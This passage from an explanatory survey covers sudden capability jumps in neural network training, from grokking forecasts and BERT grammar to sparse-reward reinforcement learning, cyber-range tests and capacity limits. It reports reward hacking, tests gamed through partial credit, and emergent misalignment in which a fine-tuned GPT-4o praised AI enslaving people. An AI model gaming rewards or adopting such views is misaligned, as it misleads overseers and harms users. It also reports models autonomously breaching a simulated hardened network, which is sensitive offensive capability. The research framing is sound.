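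*ILDR* (2026) proposes a measure of the geometry of a network's internal representations. Intervening on this measure changed the timing of grokking. Stopping training soon after the measure's signal shortened runs by 18.6% on average, but the networks' performance at that point varied greatly between runs.

*Less is More* (2025) uses only the training data to estimate how many dimensions a network's representations occupy locally. In seven networks that learned addition modulo 197, this number dropped in the five that grokked but not in the two that didn't. However, those two had the least training data, so the amount of data would have separated the runs just as well.

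### Forecasts for individual runs

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, fixed a forecasting rule in advance and counted how often it was right. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language with repeated passages, with the same settings but different random starts. They learned to continue a repeated passage between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The rule predicted that this jump would come 825 to 1,125 steps after the score for the previous-token head's strength reached 0.10.

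After calibrating the rule on half of these runs, Howe tested it on the other half. The next three tests used new networks, which Howe trained only after committing to the rule:

| Test | Jumps inside the predicted window |
|---|---|
| Same settings | 15 of 15 |
| Wider network, less repetition | 10 of 10 |
| Different artificial language | 9 of 10 |
| New learning rate, with a revised rule | 5 of 5 |

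The window in the original rule is 300 steps wide. The first 30 networks made the jump within a range of 1,750 steps, so a window placed at random in that range would catch only about one in six. The signal therefore contains information about each run. A rule based on training loss ranked the runs equally well, but its typical warning came only 50 steps ahead, compared with 975.

Howe revised the rule because halving the learning rate or the number of examples per step more than doubled the delay between the signal and the jump. Across 80 runs, the signal typically came about 84% of the way to the jump, so the new rule predicts a jump at between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step at which the signal appeared. For a signal at step 5,000, the window runs from step 5,550 to step 6,800, more than four times as wide as before. The wider window made the last test easier to pass, although the actual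 results fell in a narrower range, between 1.16 and 1.23.

A useful warning signal should also be absent when no jump is coming. Howe trained fifteen networks that could not learn the skill, ten on text without repetition and five with only one layer, and the signal never appeared. Howe then trained ten networks on a designed language in which the previous token is useful for another reason. These networks could not learn to continue repeated passages, but the signal appeared in all ten. Counting the signal only when the behaviour also improved slightly at the same time removed these false alarms.

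Howe's attempts to forecast grokking were less successful. One signal seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it failed a follow-up test because it also appeared in networks that never generalised.

The successful forecasts relied on a mechanism researchers already understood and on a set of similar runs for calibration. Howe points out that most abilities developers worry about have no known precursor, and that a company training a very large model usually has only one run.

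## Sudden capability changes in large training runs

Howe's forecasts worked for two-layer networks and an artificial language. Commercial language models have billions of weights and go through several kinds of training. Pretraining teaches a network to predict text. Developers then usually use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, and fine-tuning on smaller, selected sets of examples. The network normally keeps the same units throughout each run, so recruitment cannot explain a jump within a run. Compounding weights and thresholds still can, but they act differently in each kind of training.

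### Grammar in masked language models

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, studied the pretraining of BERT, a transformer that learns to fill in hidden words. They trained the standard 12-layer version on Wikipedia and a collection of books, with 15% of the tokens hidden, and analysed the first 300,000 steps of three runs with different random starts. In every run, the loss dropped steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000.

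At the start of the drop, some attention heads began to specialise in grammatical relations. In "old cats sleep", for example, "old" modifies "cats", and a head might link the two. Chen and colleagues measured how often the heads' strongest links matched a grammatical analysis of the sentence. This score rose sharply and levelled off while the loss was still falling. The models began to do well on BLiMP only after this. BLiMP tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to a similar ungrammatical one.

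The way the model was scored did not cause this jump, because the loss that dropped is the one that training reduces. Both steps also remained when Chen and colleagues used continuous measures of grammar. The learning rate did not cause the jump either, because its planned increase had ended by training step 10,000.

Still, the jump was less sudden than those in small networks, taking about half as long as all the training before it. The formula that Chen and colleagues used to date each step can't show that a jump happened, because it finds the point where a curve bends upwards most sharply, and even a very smooth curve has such a point. The agreement between the three runs is better evidence of a jump.

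To find out whether the attention pattern mattered, they added a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma(i, j)$$

The sum covers pairs of grammatically linked words, and γ is the largest attention weight between the two words. A positive λ penalises the pattern and a negative λ rewards it. Models trained with the penalty throughout never acquired the harder parts of grammar. This is much stronger evidence than comparing finished models, where Chen and colleagues had found no correlation between the attention pattern and ability. But the penalty also discourages a model from attending to words that are useful for other reasons, so some loss of performance was to be expected.

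Rewarding the attention pattern lowered the loss early on but raised it later. In these models, the grammar scores began to rise while the pattern was still strengthening, which suggests that the pattern only has to reach a certain strength for the scores to improve.

With the penalty, there was also an earlier drop in the loss, at about step 6,000. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that another strategy normally competes with the grammatical one. Penalising the pattern for only the first 3,000 steps gave better models for a while, but the advantage faded with longer training.

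Compounding fits these results best. Attention to related words helps little until later layers can use it, and later layers can't learn to use it until it exists. The threshold inside attention probably makes the change more sudden. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that nobody has fully established how the specialisation of attention heads relates to saddle-to-saddle dynamics in realistic transformers.

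### Public checkpoints and the logarithmic axis

Chen and colleagues had to train their own models to see the drop. Researchers can now study other people's training runs, because the developers of Pythia, OLMo and other models have published checkpoints. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports that a Pythia model with a billion weights rose from about 50% on BLiMP, which is chance, to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training, while its activations changed substantially. An OLMo model of the same size improved in stages, at about 2 billion, 4 billion and 33 billion tokens.

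Pythia's rise looks sudden compared with the whole training period studied, since it ended within the first 1.4% of the 286 billion tokens the model had seen by the last checkpoint studied. But it lasted about 30 times as long as the flat stretch before it. These figures come from a few selected checkpoints, so the real rise may have been shorter, but they don't establish a long plateau followed by a jump.

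A study of word forms has the same difficulty. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts such as "I love" and compared the probabilities of "books." and "book." as continuations, using 27 Pythia checkpoints at each of several model sizes. The probabilities stayed level until some point before 100 million training tokens, rose until somewhere between 1 billion and 10 billion, and then mostly settled. By then the correct forms were about 30 to 35 times as probable as the incorrect ones.

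The three phases appeared in probabilities rather than right-or-wrong scores, so a scoring threshold did not produce them. But the rise again lasted at least nine times as long as the wait before it. The rise also began at about the same point in models with 70 million and 12 billion weights, so extra units did not determine when learning began, at least in this range.

Shirin Abkenar and colleagues found that in Pythia, word meanings settled much later, after 100 billion tokens. They measured this by comparing the model's internal vectors for a word with those at the final checkpoint. This measure may exaggerate the delay, because every network matches its own final state at the end, however early it learned the word's meaning.

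Graphs of such long runs usually have a logarithmic axis, which can make ordinary learning look sudden. Take a network that learns fastest at the very first step and slows down steadily, so that its score at time t is

$$1 - e^{-t/\tau}$$

The curve has no plateau, but on a logarithmic axis from τ/1,000 to 1,000τ it looks flat, climbs from 10% to 90% within 22% of the width, and looks flat again. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* makes a related criticism, that most studies report transitions only after putting compute or training steps on a logarithmic scale. It used the ordinary step count instead, for a model with 3.6 million weights that learned Shakespeare letter by letter, so the abrupt changes it found do not come from a logarithmic axis.

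Jumps are easier to find in large models when researchers look at narrower skills. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a study in which Chang and colleagues tracked the loss on each of a million tokens through five pretraining runs. The loss on some tokens rose or fell suddenly, at consistent points in different runs. The survey also describes work by Zucchet and colleagues in which models acquired factual knowledge after a long plateau in performance. Attention circuits for recalling facts formed during that plateau.

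### Why the total loss stays smooth

A language model's total loss averages over all these skills. In 2023, Eric Michaud and colleagues suggested that models learn separate units of ability, each perhaps abruptly, and that the total falls smoothly because the units occur in the data at very different frequencies. *Position* describes a version of this idea that Yoonsoo Nam and colleagues worked out mathematically. Each skill has its own pair of weights, as in the linear network with two weights, and learns at a speed proportional to how often it comes up. If f is the fraction of training examples that need skill k, and u₀ is the small starting strength, the strength of the skill at time t is

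$$u_k(t) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1}{u_0} - 1\right)e^{-2 f_k t}}$$

Suppose that the frequencies follow a power law in which skill k comes up in proportion to 1/k². The second skill is then a quarter as common as the first, and the tenth a hundredth as common. With a starting strength of one millionth, and with time measured in units of how long the first skill takes to reach half strength, the skills develop as follows:

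| Skill | Share of examples | Reaches 10% | Reaches 50% | Reaches 90% | Share of initial loss left once the model has learned the list up to here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 0.84 | 1 | 1.16 | 39% |
| 2 | 15% | 3.4 | 4 | 4.6 | 24% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 84 | 100 | 116 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 0.006% | 8,410 | 10,000 | 11,590 | 0.6% |

The first two skills produce visible drops in the total loss. From the seventh onwards, each skill reaches 10% before the previous one has reached 90%. The hundredth skill stays below 10% for 8,410 units of time, but learning it removes only about 1% of the remaining loss, which is too little to notice in the total.

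The total itself follows a power law. Since skill k takes k² units of time, the model has learned about √t skills by time t, and the remaining loss is roughly proportional to 1/√t. A hundred times as much training cuts it about tenfold. More generally, if frequencies fall in proportion to k to the power −(1 + α), the loss falls in proportion to

$$t^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$$

A smooth scaling curve is therefore what a long list of separately learned skills would produce.

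The individual jumps are mild, as in the two-weight network. Skills that depend on longer chains of small weights would rise more sharply, but the total would still look smooth.

*Position* reports that the model, after being calibrated on a single skill, predicted how a two-layer ReLU network learned a set of parity tasks with power-law frequencies. However, the experimenters had divided that problem into separate skills beforehand. The skills a network learns from ordinary text are not separated in advance, and they depend on one another, as grammar depended on attention in BERT.

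Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for hidden jumps without listing the skills in advance. Their method, POLCA, uses the fact that weights move mostly within a limited number of directions during training. It splits the change in each example's loss into contributions from movement along such directions, then groups examples whose losses changed in similar ways. It found groups that correspond to recognisable skills in both artificial arithmetic and English text.

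Splitting the loss by direction can reveal a jump that doesn't show even in the loss on a single example, for instance when progress on one part of the problem coincides with a setback on another. It also gives researchers many curves to search, and some will look abrupt by chance. The arithmetic results are more convincing because the skills arithmetic requires are known independently.

### Reinforcement learning with all-or-nothing rewards

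Pretraining gives the model a correct answer to learn from at every token, while in reinforcement learning the model produces its own answers and training makes high-reward answers more probable. If the reward is 1 for a fully correct answer and 0 for anything else, a model that almost never succeeds has almost nothing to learn from.

A simple calculation shows why training on reward can be far slower than training on correct answers when success is rare. Let z be the raw score of the correct approach minus that of the alternatives, so that the probability of success, p, is the logistic function of z. Suppose that training can adjust z directly. If training shows the model the correct answer and reduces −ln p, as in pretraining, z rises at the rate 1 − p. If it instead increases the average reward, which is p, z rises at the rate p(1 − p), which is smaller by a factor of p.

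| Initial success rate | Time to reach 10%, learning from correct answers | Time to reach 10%, learning from rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5 | 95 |
| 0.1% | 4.8 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 7.1 | 10,004 |
| Further time from 10% to 90% | 13.3 | 26.6 |

When a model learns from rewards and starts with a success rate of 0.1%, the rise in its success rate takes less than 3% as long as the plateau before it. The same model, starting from the same point, has almost no plateau when it learns by copying correct answers.

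Plotting small probabilities on an ordinary scale only partly explains the plateau. A logarithmic scale would also show slow progress followed by acceleration, because success only doubles, from 0.1% to 0.2%, in the first half of the wait.

In 2025, Yiyou Sun and colleagues reported a jump of this kind. They trained language models on families of programming problems that the original models couldn't solve even with many attempts. Reward stayed near zero for a long time, and then accuracy climbed abruptly to almost 100%. A warm-up stage with finer-grained rewards helped.

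Suppose a program must pass ten tests, and each attempt has an independent 50% chance of passing each one. Only about one attempt in a thousand passes all ten, so an all-or-nothing reward may leave the model on the plateau. If each passed test earns a tenth of the reward, the average reward is half the maximum and the model can learn quickly. However, partial credit can also favour programs that pass the easy tests without solving the problem.

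In this case, a pass mark in the reward delays the learning itself. Rescoring a finished model's answers, as Schaeffer and colleagues did, doesn't change the model, but changing the reward changes what the model learns and when. The reward is also what training optimizes, so there is no separate loss that might have been improving smoothly during the delay.

Compounding is also part of the explanation, because each success makes further successes more frequent. But the calculation has only one adjustable number, so the effect requires neither several weights growing together nor new units. In a language model, the compounding of weights could make the plateau even longer.

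Real training is noisier than this calculation. A common method samples several answers to the same problem and compares their rewards. If each answer has a 0.1% chance of being correct, a set of 16 will all fail 98.4% of the time, and the model learns nothing from comparing them because their rewards are equal. The timing of the jump therefore depends partly on when the first correct answers happen to be sampled.

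Some methods also divide the rewards by their spread, which amplifies rare successes. In the idealised calculation, this shortens the plateau from 1,000 units to about 58, which is still longer than the 10.7 units the rise then takes.

A sudden rise in reward may also mean that the model has found a shortcut. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes research by Abahana and colleagues (2026) on reinforcement learning with rewards based on human preferences. They compared successive checkpoints and separated reward hacking, in which the reward rises while the quality that users see falls, from cases in which both fall. Signals such as changes in the variety of a model's answers helped predict later reward hacking. When one case that led to reward hacking was paired with one that did not, their predictive model gave the first a higher risk score 82% of the time. Researchers therefore need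 an independent test of the skill as well as the reward curve.

### Fine-tuning and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning usually starts from a capable model, so a short run can change its behaviour substantially. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The resulting model also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming. About 20% of its answers to a set of selected questions were misaligned, and some praised the idea of AI enslaving people. The original model gave no misaligned answers to the same questions. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment.

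"Emergent" here means that the bad behavior was much broader than the training data, not that it appeared suddenly. Comparing the model before and after training cannot show whether the change was sudden.

In other research from 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues tracked emergent misalignment during training. They produced it in smaller models with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that training adjusts while the original weights stay frozen. Their simplest adapter had rank one, which means it responds to one direction in a layer's input and adds one direction to the layer's output. This direction turned sharply within a short stretch of training, and the turn corresponded to a rapid change in the model's behaviour.

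Compounding explains this change better than recruitment does. A rank-one adapter's effect is the product of its incoming and outgoing weights, so each set affects how fast the other can learn, and one set normally starts at zero. The adapter is in effect one extra linear hidden unit, which brings this case closer to recruitment than anything in pretraining, but the unit was present from the first step and the change came later. The unit also adds no capacity, because its contribution is equivalent to a change in the existing weights.

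Thresholds probably matter as well. The probability that a model gives one kind of reply rather than another depends on their relative scores. If a misaligned reply trails the ordinary one by 6 points of raw score, its probability is 0.25%. If it trails by 3 points, the probability is 4.7%, and at 1.4 points it is about 20%. A steady shift towards misaligned replies would therefore be nearly invisible at first. Betley and colleagues also had another model rate each answer's alignment from 0 to 100, and counted only answers below a cutoff of 30 as misaligned.

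The training loss does not show which of these explanations is correct, because it measures how well the model imitates the insecure code, and the unrelated questions are not in the training data. The loss could fall smoothly while the model's general behavior changed abruptly, or fall abruptly while that behavior changed gradually.

Measurements inside the model may be more useful. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as malice or flattery. Personality changes during fine-tuning correlate strongly with movement along these directions, so researchers can monitor how far the model has moved instead of waiting for bad answers. They can also estimate before training which examples will cause such movement.

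Fine-tuning can also bring out an ability in models that otherwise seem to lack it. The same survey reports that when Snell and colleagues fine-tuned models on a target task, the ability emerged in less capable models than before. They used only small models to measure how this shift depended on the amount of fine-tuning data, and could then predict whether the ability would have emerged in models with up to four times as much training compute. This suggests that models just below an apparent threshold often have part of the ability already, although fine-tuning may also have taught them some of it.

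### Jumps between released models

The most publicised jumps are differences between one released model and the next. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on 1 December 2026, describes tests on the institute's hardest simulated company network, which AISI had built without any deliberate way in. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never broke into it. Two newer OpenAI models did so in every completed run, 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

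Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that the models' only goal was to recover a scrambled form of the password of the research network's main administrator account, and that they had to work out the intermediate steps themselves. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended.

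These results compare models at the end of separate training processes, rather than tracking one model during training. Successive models can also differ in size, data, architecture and reinforcement learning. The comparison between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol would look the same whether Astra acquired its hacking skills gradually over months of training or in a day. It therefore gives no reason to prefer compounding, thresholds or added units as an explanation of jumps during training.

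It also leaves open whether any skill is much better in the newer models. An end-to-end score gives credit only if the whole chain of steps succeeds. Suppose that a task has 20 steps, and that an older model gets each step right 85% of the time without a second chance. Several different changes could turn near-certain failure into frequent success:

| Difference in the newer model | Older model's success rate | Newer model's success rate |
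|---|---|---|
| Gets each step right 99% of the time | 4% | 82% |
| No better at any step, but notices mistakes and tries each step up to three times | 4% | 93% |
| Can do one step that was impossible for an older model with 99% success on the rest | 0% | 82% |

Only the last row contains a jump in a particular skill. In the middle row, the model is more persistent but no better at any step. The figures are invented, and real attempts at different steps are not independent, but one could not distinguish the cases using only the end-to-end score.

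AISI's earlier tests show that partial scores can reveal progress that an end-to-end score misses. They used a less secure simulation called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of completed steps rose from 1.7 for the oldest model to 9.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The best single run completed 22 steps, so an end-to-end score would have been zero for all seven models.

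Then, in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in three out of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6 with the same larger budget of 100 million tokens. The best model's rate of finishing the whole attack jumped from zero to 30%, while its average number of completed steps rose by about 40%.

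Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with a budget of 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million. A larger token budget can therefore move a model closer to an end-to-end threshold without changing its weights.

Partial scores also show where models fail. *RangeFactory* (2026) tested models on 1,148 simulated networks. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 23.5% of the attacks and made 32.9% of the possible progress on average. If a completed attack counts as full progress, its failed attempts got only about 12% of the way on average, so it usually failed early.

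For the Astra models, the most direct comparison of separate skills comes from the security company Irregular. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports the following average success rates on short tasks:

| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% |

These differences are far smaller than the difference between never succeeding and always succeeding. They fit the idea that moderate gains in reliability, multiplied over a long attack, produced the result on Zero Energy. But scores can't exceed 100%, so tests this easy could also fail to show a large improvement on harder problems.

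Some evidence suggests that the newer models behaved in new ways as well as making fewer mistakes. According to Help Net Security, the models formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulations, but those were easier and may not have required it.

An end-to-end score hides further progress once it is perfect, just as it hides early progress while it is zero. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both succeeded every time, but GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

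To find out whether a skill improved suddenly, testers would have to start both the older and the newer models at several points along the attack and score each part separately. Mathur reports that AISI plans a limited version of this, giving the next Zero Energy two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. Even then, only the developer could determine when a skill appeared during training, by running the same tests on saved checkpoints.

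## When a network is too small for the task

Testing saved checkpoints can show when a skill appeared, but not why a skill never appeared. The network may lack capacity, meaning that no setting of its weights solves the task. Training may be unable to reach a solution from its starting point, even though one exists. Or training may have stopped too early. Only a lack of capacity strictly requires a larger network or a different architecture.

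Cascade-correlation adds a unit whenever the error stops falling noticeably, whether the network is too small or only on a plateau. In *Developmental Transitions*, Shultz says that such a stall may mean the network has reached the limit of its present structure. But this is weak evidence, since even the linear network with two weights goes through a plateau, though it has all the capacity it needs.

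### Exclusive-or

The simplest proof that a network is too small concerns exclusive-or. There are two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the correct answer is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. In a network without hidden units, the output unit's net input is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. Suppose the answer counts as 1 when this sum is positive and as 0 when it is negative. With a logistic output unit, that is the same as an output above or below 0.5. To get all four cases right, the weights must meet four conditions:

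| x₁ | x₂ | Correct answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | b < 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ + b > 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ + b > 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + b < 0 |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, but adding the first and last gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0. Both cannot be true, so no weights work, and neither more training nor different starting weights can help. If the output unit is linear and training reduces the squared error, the network does best by answering 0.5 every time. The learning curve falls to an average squared error of 0.25 and stays there.

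One hidden unit is enough to solve the problem if the inputs also connect directly to the output. Let the hidden unit h be 1 when x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 is positive and 0 otherwise, so that it detects when both inputs are on. The output unit then uses the net input x₁ + x₂ − 2h − 0.5:

| x₁ | x₂ | h | Net input of the output unit | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
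| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |

The same design works with logistic units. If all the weights and biases are ten times as large, every output comes within 0.01 of the correct value.

Exclusive-or needs two hidden units only if the inputs reach the output solely through the hidden units and the activation function never switches between rising and falling, as with the logistic function and the ReLU. With one such hidden unit, the output can only rise or only fall as the unit's net input rises. The answer then depends on whether one weighted sum passes a cutoff, and the same contradiction arises. One hidden unit that squares its net input is enough, even without direct connections from the inputs to the output. With weights of 1 and −1, it computes (x₁ − x₂)², which is exclusive-or. Whether a network is too small therefore depends on its connections and activation functions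 as well as its number of units.

### Limits of depth

A transformer can also have too few layers. Each layer works only with what earlier layers have produced, so a task that takes many steps in sequence may need more layers than the transformer has.

In a standard test, the network reads a list of rearrangements of five objects and has to name the single rearrangement with the same effect as carrying out the whole list in order. The list draws on 60 different rearrangements, so a blind guess is right 1.7% of the time. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) explain in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that, under standard conjectures in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can solve such tasks for lists of every length. Widening the layers does not remove the limit unless the width grows faster than any power of the list's length.

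Lists of limited length are easier. To combine eight rearrangements, a network can combine neighbouring pairs, then combine the four results in pairs, and then the last two. This takes three rounds, and a list twice as long takes only one more. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that

$$4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$$

layers are enough for n items, so 32 layers can handle 64 items and 80 layers can handle about 262,000. (The paper gives 107 and 440,000, which leaves out the rounding up.)

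They then trained transformers on lists of up to 1,024 items. For each network size, they took the best run and recorded how far into a list it stayed at least 95% accurate. Doubling that distance took about five more layers. On their fitted line, 12 layers reach about 55 items and 24 layers reach about 310. In six-layer networks, doubling the width added only about seven items.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports similar limits. Networks with two, four and eight layers could follow only about 8, 30 and 110 items, respectively, even when training supplied the correct running result at every position.

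A transformer can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so the same layers run again on the new result. In experiments by He and colleagues, four-layer networks trained to write the running result after each item were right every time, at all lengths up to 128. When filler replaced the written steps, accuracy fell to chance, between 1.5% and 1.9%.

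*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes a task that no fixed-depth transformer can solve in a single step, but that a one-layer transformer can solve by writing intermediate steps. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) proves that even a small increase in the number of steps lets transformers solve problems they otherwise could not. So a network too shallow to answer in one step can sometimes solve the task without more layers. Its performance could jump when it starts writing out intermediate steps, even if no units are added.

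These theorems concern inputs that grow without limit and may not matter at ordinary lengths. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) notes that one such bound takes effect only for astronomically long inputs.

A failure on a short input may therefore have another cause. He and colleagues described the rearrangement task in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Without written steps, no model scored above 3%, even on lists of four items. The models did equally badly on a version in which the order makes no difference, which a single pass can solve at any length. Limited depth cannot explain that failure, so it probably was not the main obstacle on the short lists either.

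### Limits of storage

A network can also run out of room for facts. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-style transformers on random sequences of tokens, which contain no pattern to learn, and measured how much better the trained networks predicted these sequences than blind guessing would. As the dataset grew, the total amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits per parameter raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

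At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size whose training text took up around 7,000 gigabytes, so it cannot have stored all of that text word for word.

Other estimates are lower. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) made up facts that link a subject and a relation to a random object, and looked for the narrowest transformer that could learn them all. On their six largest datasets, these transformers stored 2.0 to 2.2 bits per parameter. The largest dataset had 49,920 facts of about 14 bits each, and a network with about 321,000 parameters learned them all.

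They also report that the number of facts a network can hold grows exponentially with its width. Going from 45 facts to 49,920 raised the necessary width only from about 3 to about 19. However, 99% of the largest network's parameters were in the table that holds a vector for each subject, object and relation. This table grows with the number of facts, so storing vastly more facts still takes many more parameters, even if the network is only slightly wider.

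Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, estimated only 0.785 bits per parameter for small transformers that memorised random answers. The estimates differ partly because they measure how much training stored in the weights, which may be less than the weights could hold if training was poor or unfinished. Basareh and colleagues cite earlier research in which networks stored two bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only one bit after 100 times. Their own networks learned much more slowly near the minimum size. When they tuned only the learning rate and the number of examples per step, the width they needed grew far faster with the number of facts.

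These estimates also apply only to facts that follow no rule. Song and Ye trained networks on half of the division problems modulo 113. If the answers were random, storing them would take about 43,000 bits, or 55,000 parameters at 0.785 bits each. Networks with slightly fewer parameters learned the problems and solved the half they had not seen, so they must have stored something more compact than a list of answers.

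### Extra width and learning time

A larger network can succeed where a smaller one fails even if both have enough capacity. Song and Ye found that the time a network takes to memorise random answers depends mainly on f, the fraction of its estimated capacity that the answers fill:

$$\text{epochs} \approx 12.07\, e^{11.1 f}$$

By this formula, a network takes about 3,100 epochs if storing the answers would use half its capacity. A network with twice as many parameters would use only a quarter of its capacity and take about 190 epochs. Anyone who stopped training both after 1,000 epochs would conclude that the smaller one lacked capacity, when it only needed more training.

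Training can also miss solutions that exist. In one experiment by He and colleagues, four-layer networks had to write fewer running results than there were items, so each step combined several items. Accuracy stayed at chance, even though such networks can follow about 30 items in one pass and combining a few at a time should have been within their capacity.

In another experiment, He and colleagues used a different set of 60 elements, for which a network of some fixed depth can handle lists of any length. Four-layer networks that did not write out intermediate steps were right only a quarter of the time on lists of 128. They had learned the part of the answer that does not depend on order and had to guess among the four remaining possibilities. He and colleagues attribute the failure to training, but the required depth could be more than four layers.

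*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) offers a theory of why extra width helps training find a solution. Its main example is sparse parity, in which k digits out of D determine the answer. If the relevant digits are already known, the network needs only a number of hidden units proportional to k, however long the input is. Finding those digits is harder, because noise can hide the faint signal about them in the early gradient. Hidden units that respond to the input in different ways give training more chances to pick up that signal.

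They measure this variety by effective width, R, which is roughly the number of truly different responses among the hidden units. Many identical units count as one. If N is the number of fresh training examples, the network can detect the relevant digits when, apart from constants and logarithmic factors,

$$N R \approx D^{\,k-1}$$

A network with half the effective width needs about twice as many examples. If the answer depends on three digits of the input, doubling the input's length quadruples the required product of effective width and number of examples. A network can therefore be wide enough to represent the solution but far too narrow to learn it in the time available.

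The proof covers an idealised learner that receives gradients with a limited error. To predict training time from it, the three had to assume that more examples make up for noisier gradients at a steady rate. Their experiments used inputs of 5 to 11 digits, three of which mattered, and the results roughly matched the predicted dependence on D². With ten digits, greater effective width shortened the time needed to fit the training examples, but beyond a certain point it no longer shortened the time needed to do well on new ones. The theory may also explain why widening a network beyond some point did not speed up learning in Barak and colleagues' work, since added units help only if they respond differently from those already there.

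Sometimes it is enough to divide the same width differently. Baherwani and colleagues kept the width of a transformer at 128 and divided it among different numbers of attention heads. On a task where each output is the parity of three out of 16 digits, a network with 128 heads of width one learned quickly. They suggest that each head searches for the right pattern separately, so having more heads makes it more likely that the network finds it. On another task, where the network must work out a rule from examples, heads this narrow learned much more slowly.

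### Runs that differ only in their random seed

The random seed determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* describes an experiment in which 200 transformers of each size, each with a different seed, were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on 40-digit numbers. Every run failed at the smallest sizes. Successful runs first appeared at three layers when the depth varied, and at two attention heads per layer when the width varied. The most common result jumped from failure to success only at a larger size. A researcher who trained one network per size would therefore probably have overestimated the threshold.

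The paper treats the smallest network with a successful run as having the minimum capacity for the task. One success proves that a network of that size has enough capacity, but repeated failures can't prove that a smaller one has too little. If 10% of runs succeed at some size, there is a 35% chance that ten runs will all fail. At the 95% confidence level, the true success rate could still be as high as 26% after ten failures with no successes, and 1.5% after 200.

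A failed run may have learned a different solution. In a second experiment, transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules, the correct grammatical one and a simpler one based on word order. On sentences where the two rules gave different answers, most of the 80 six-layer networks scored 100%, but some networks of the same size scored 0% because they consistently applied the simpler rule. Most of the three-layer networks scored around 70%, which suggests that they applied neither rule consistently.

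### Loss of plasticity

A network that could have learned a task at the start of training may be unable to learn it later. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. It can be mistaken for a lack of capacity, because in both cases a network that has learned earlier tasks struggles to learn a new one.

*SingularClip* (2026) describes several mechanisms, including one in which units stop responding to nearly all inputs. For example, a ReLU unit whose net input is negative for every training example outputs zero and receives no corrections, so its own weights cannot recover. Researchers in this field call such units dormant, but the dormant units in saddle-to-saddle dynamics are different because their small weights can still grow.

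Another mechanism involves training methods that keep running averages of past gradients, which may push the weights in the wrong direction after the task changes. A third affects networks with normalisation, which keeps activations at a standard scale. Multiplying the weights of a normalised part by ten leaves its output the same but cuts the gradient to a tenth, so learning slows as the weights grow. *AltNet* (2025) nevertheless concludes that the precise cause of plasticity loss is unknown.

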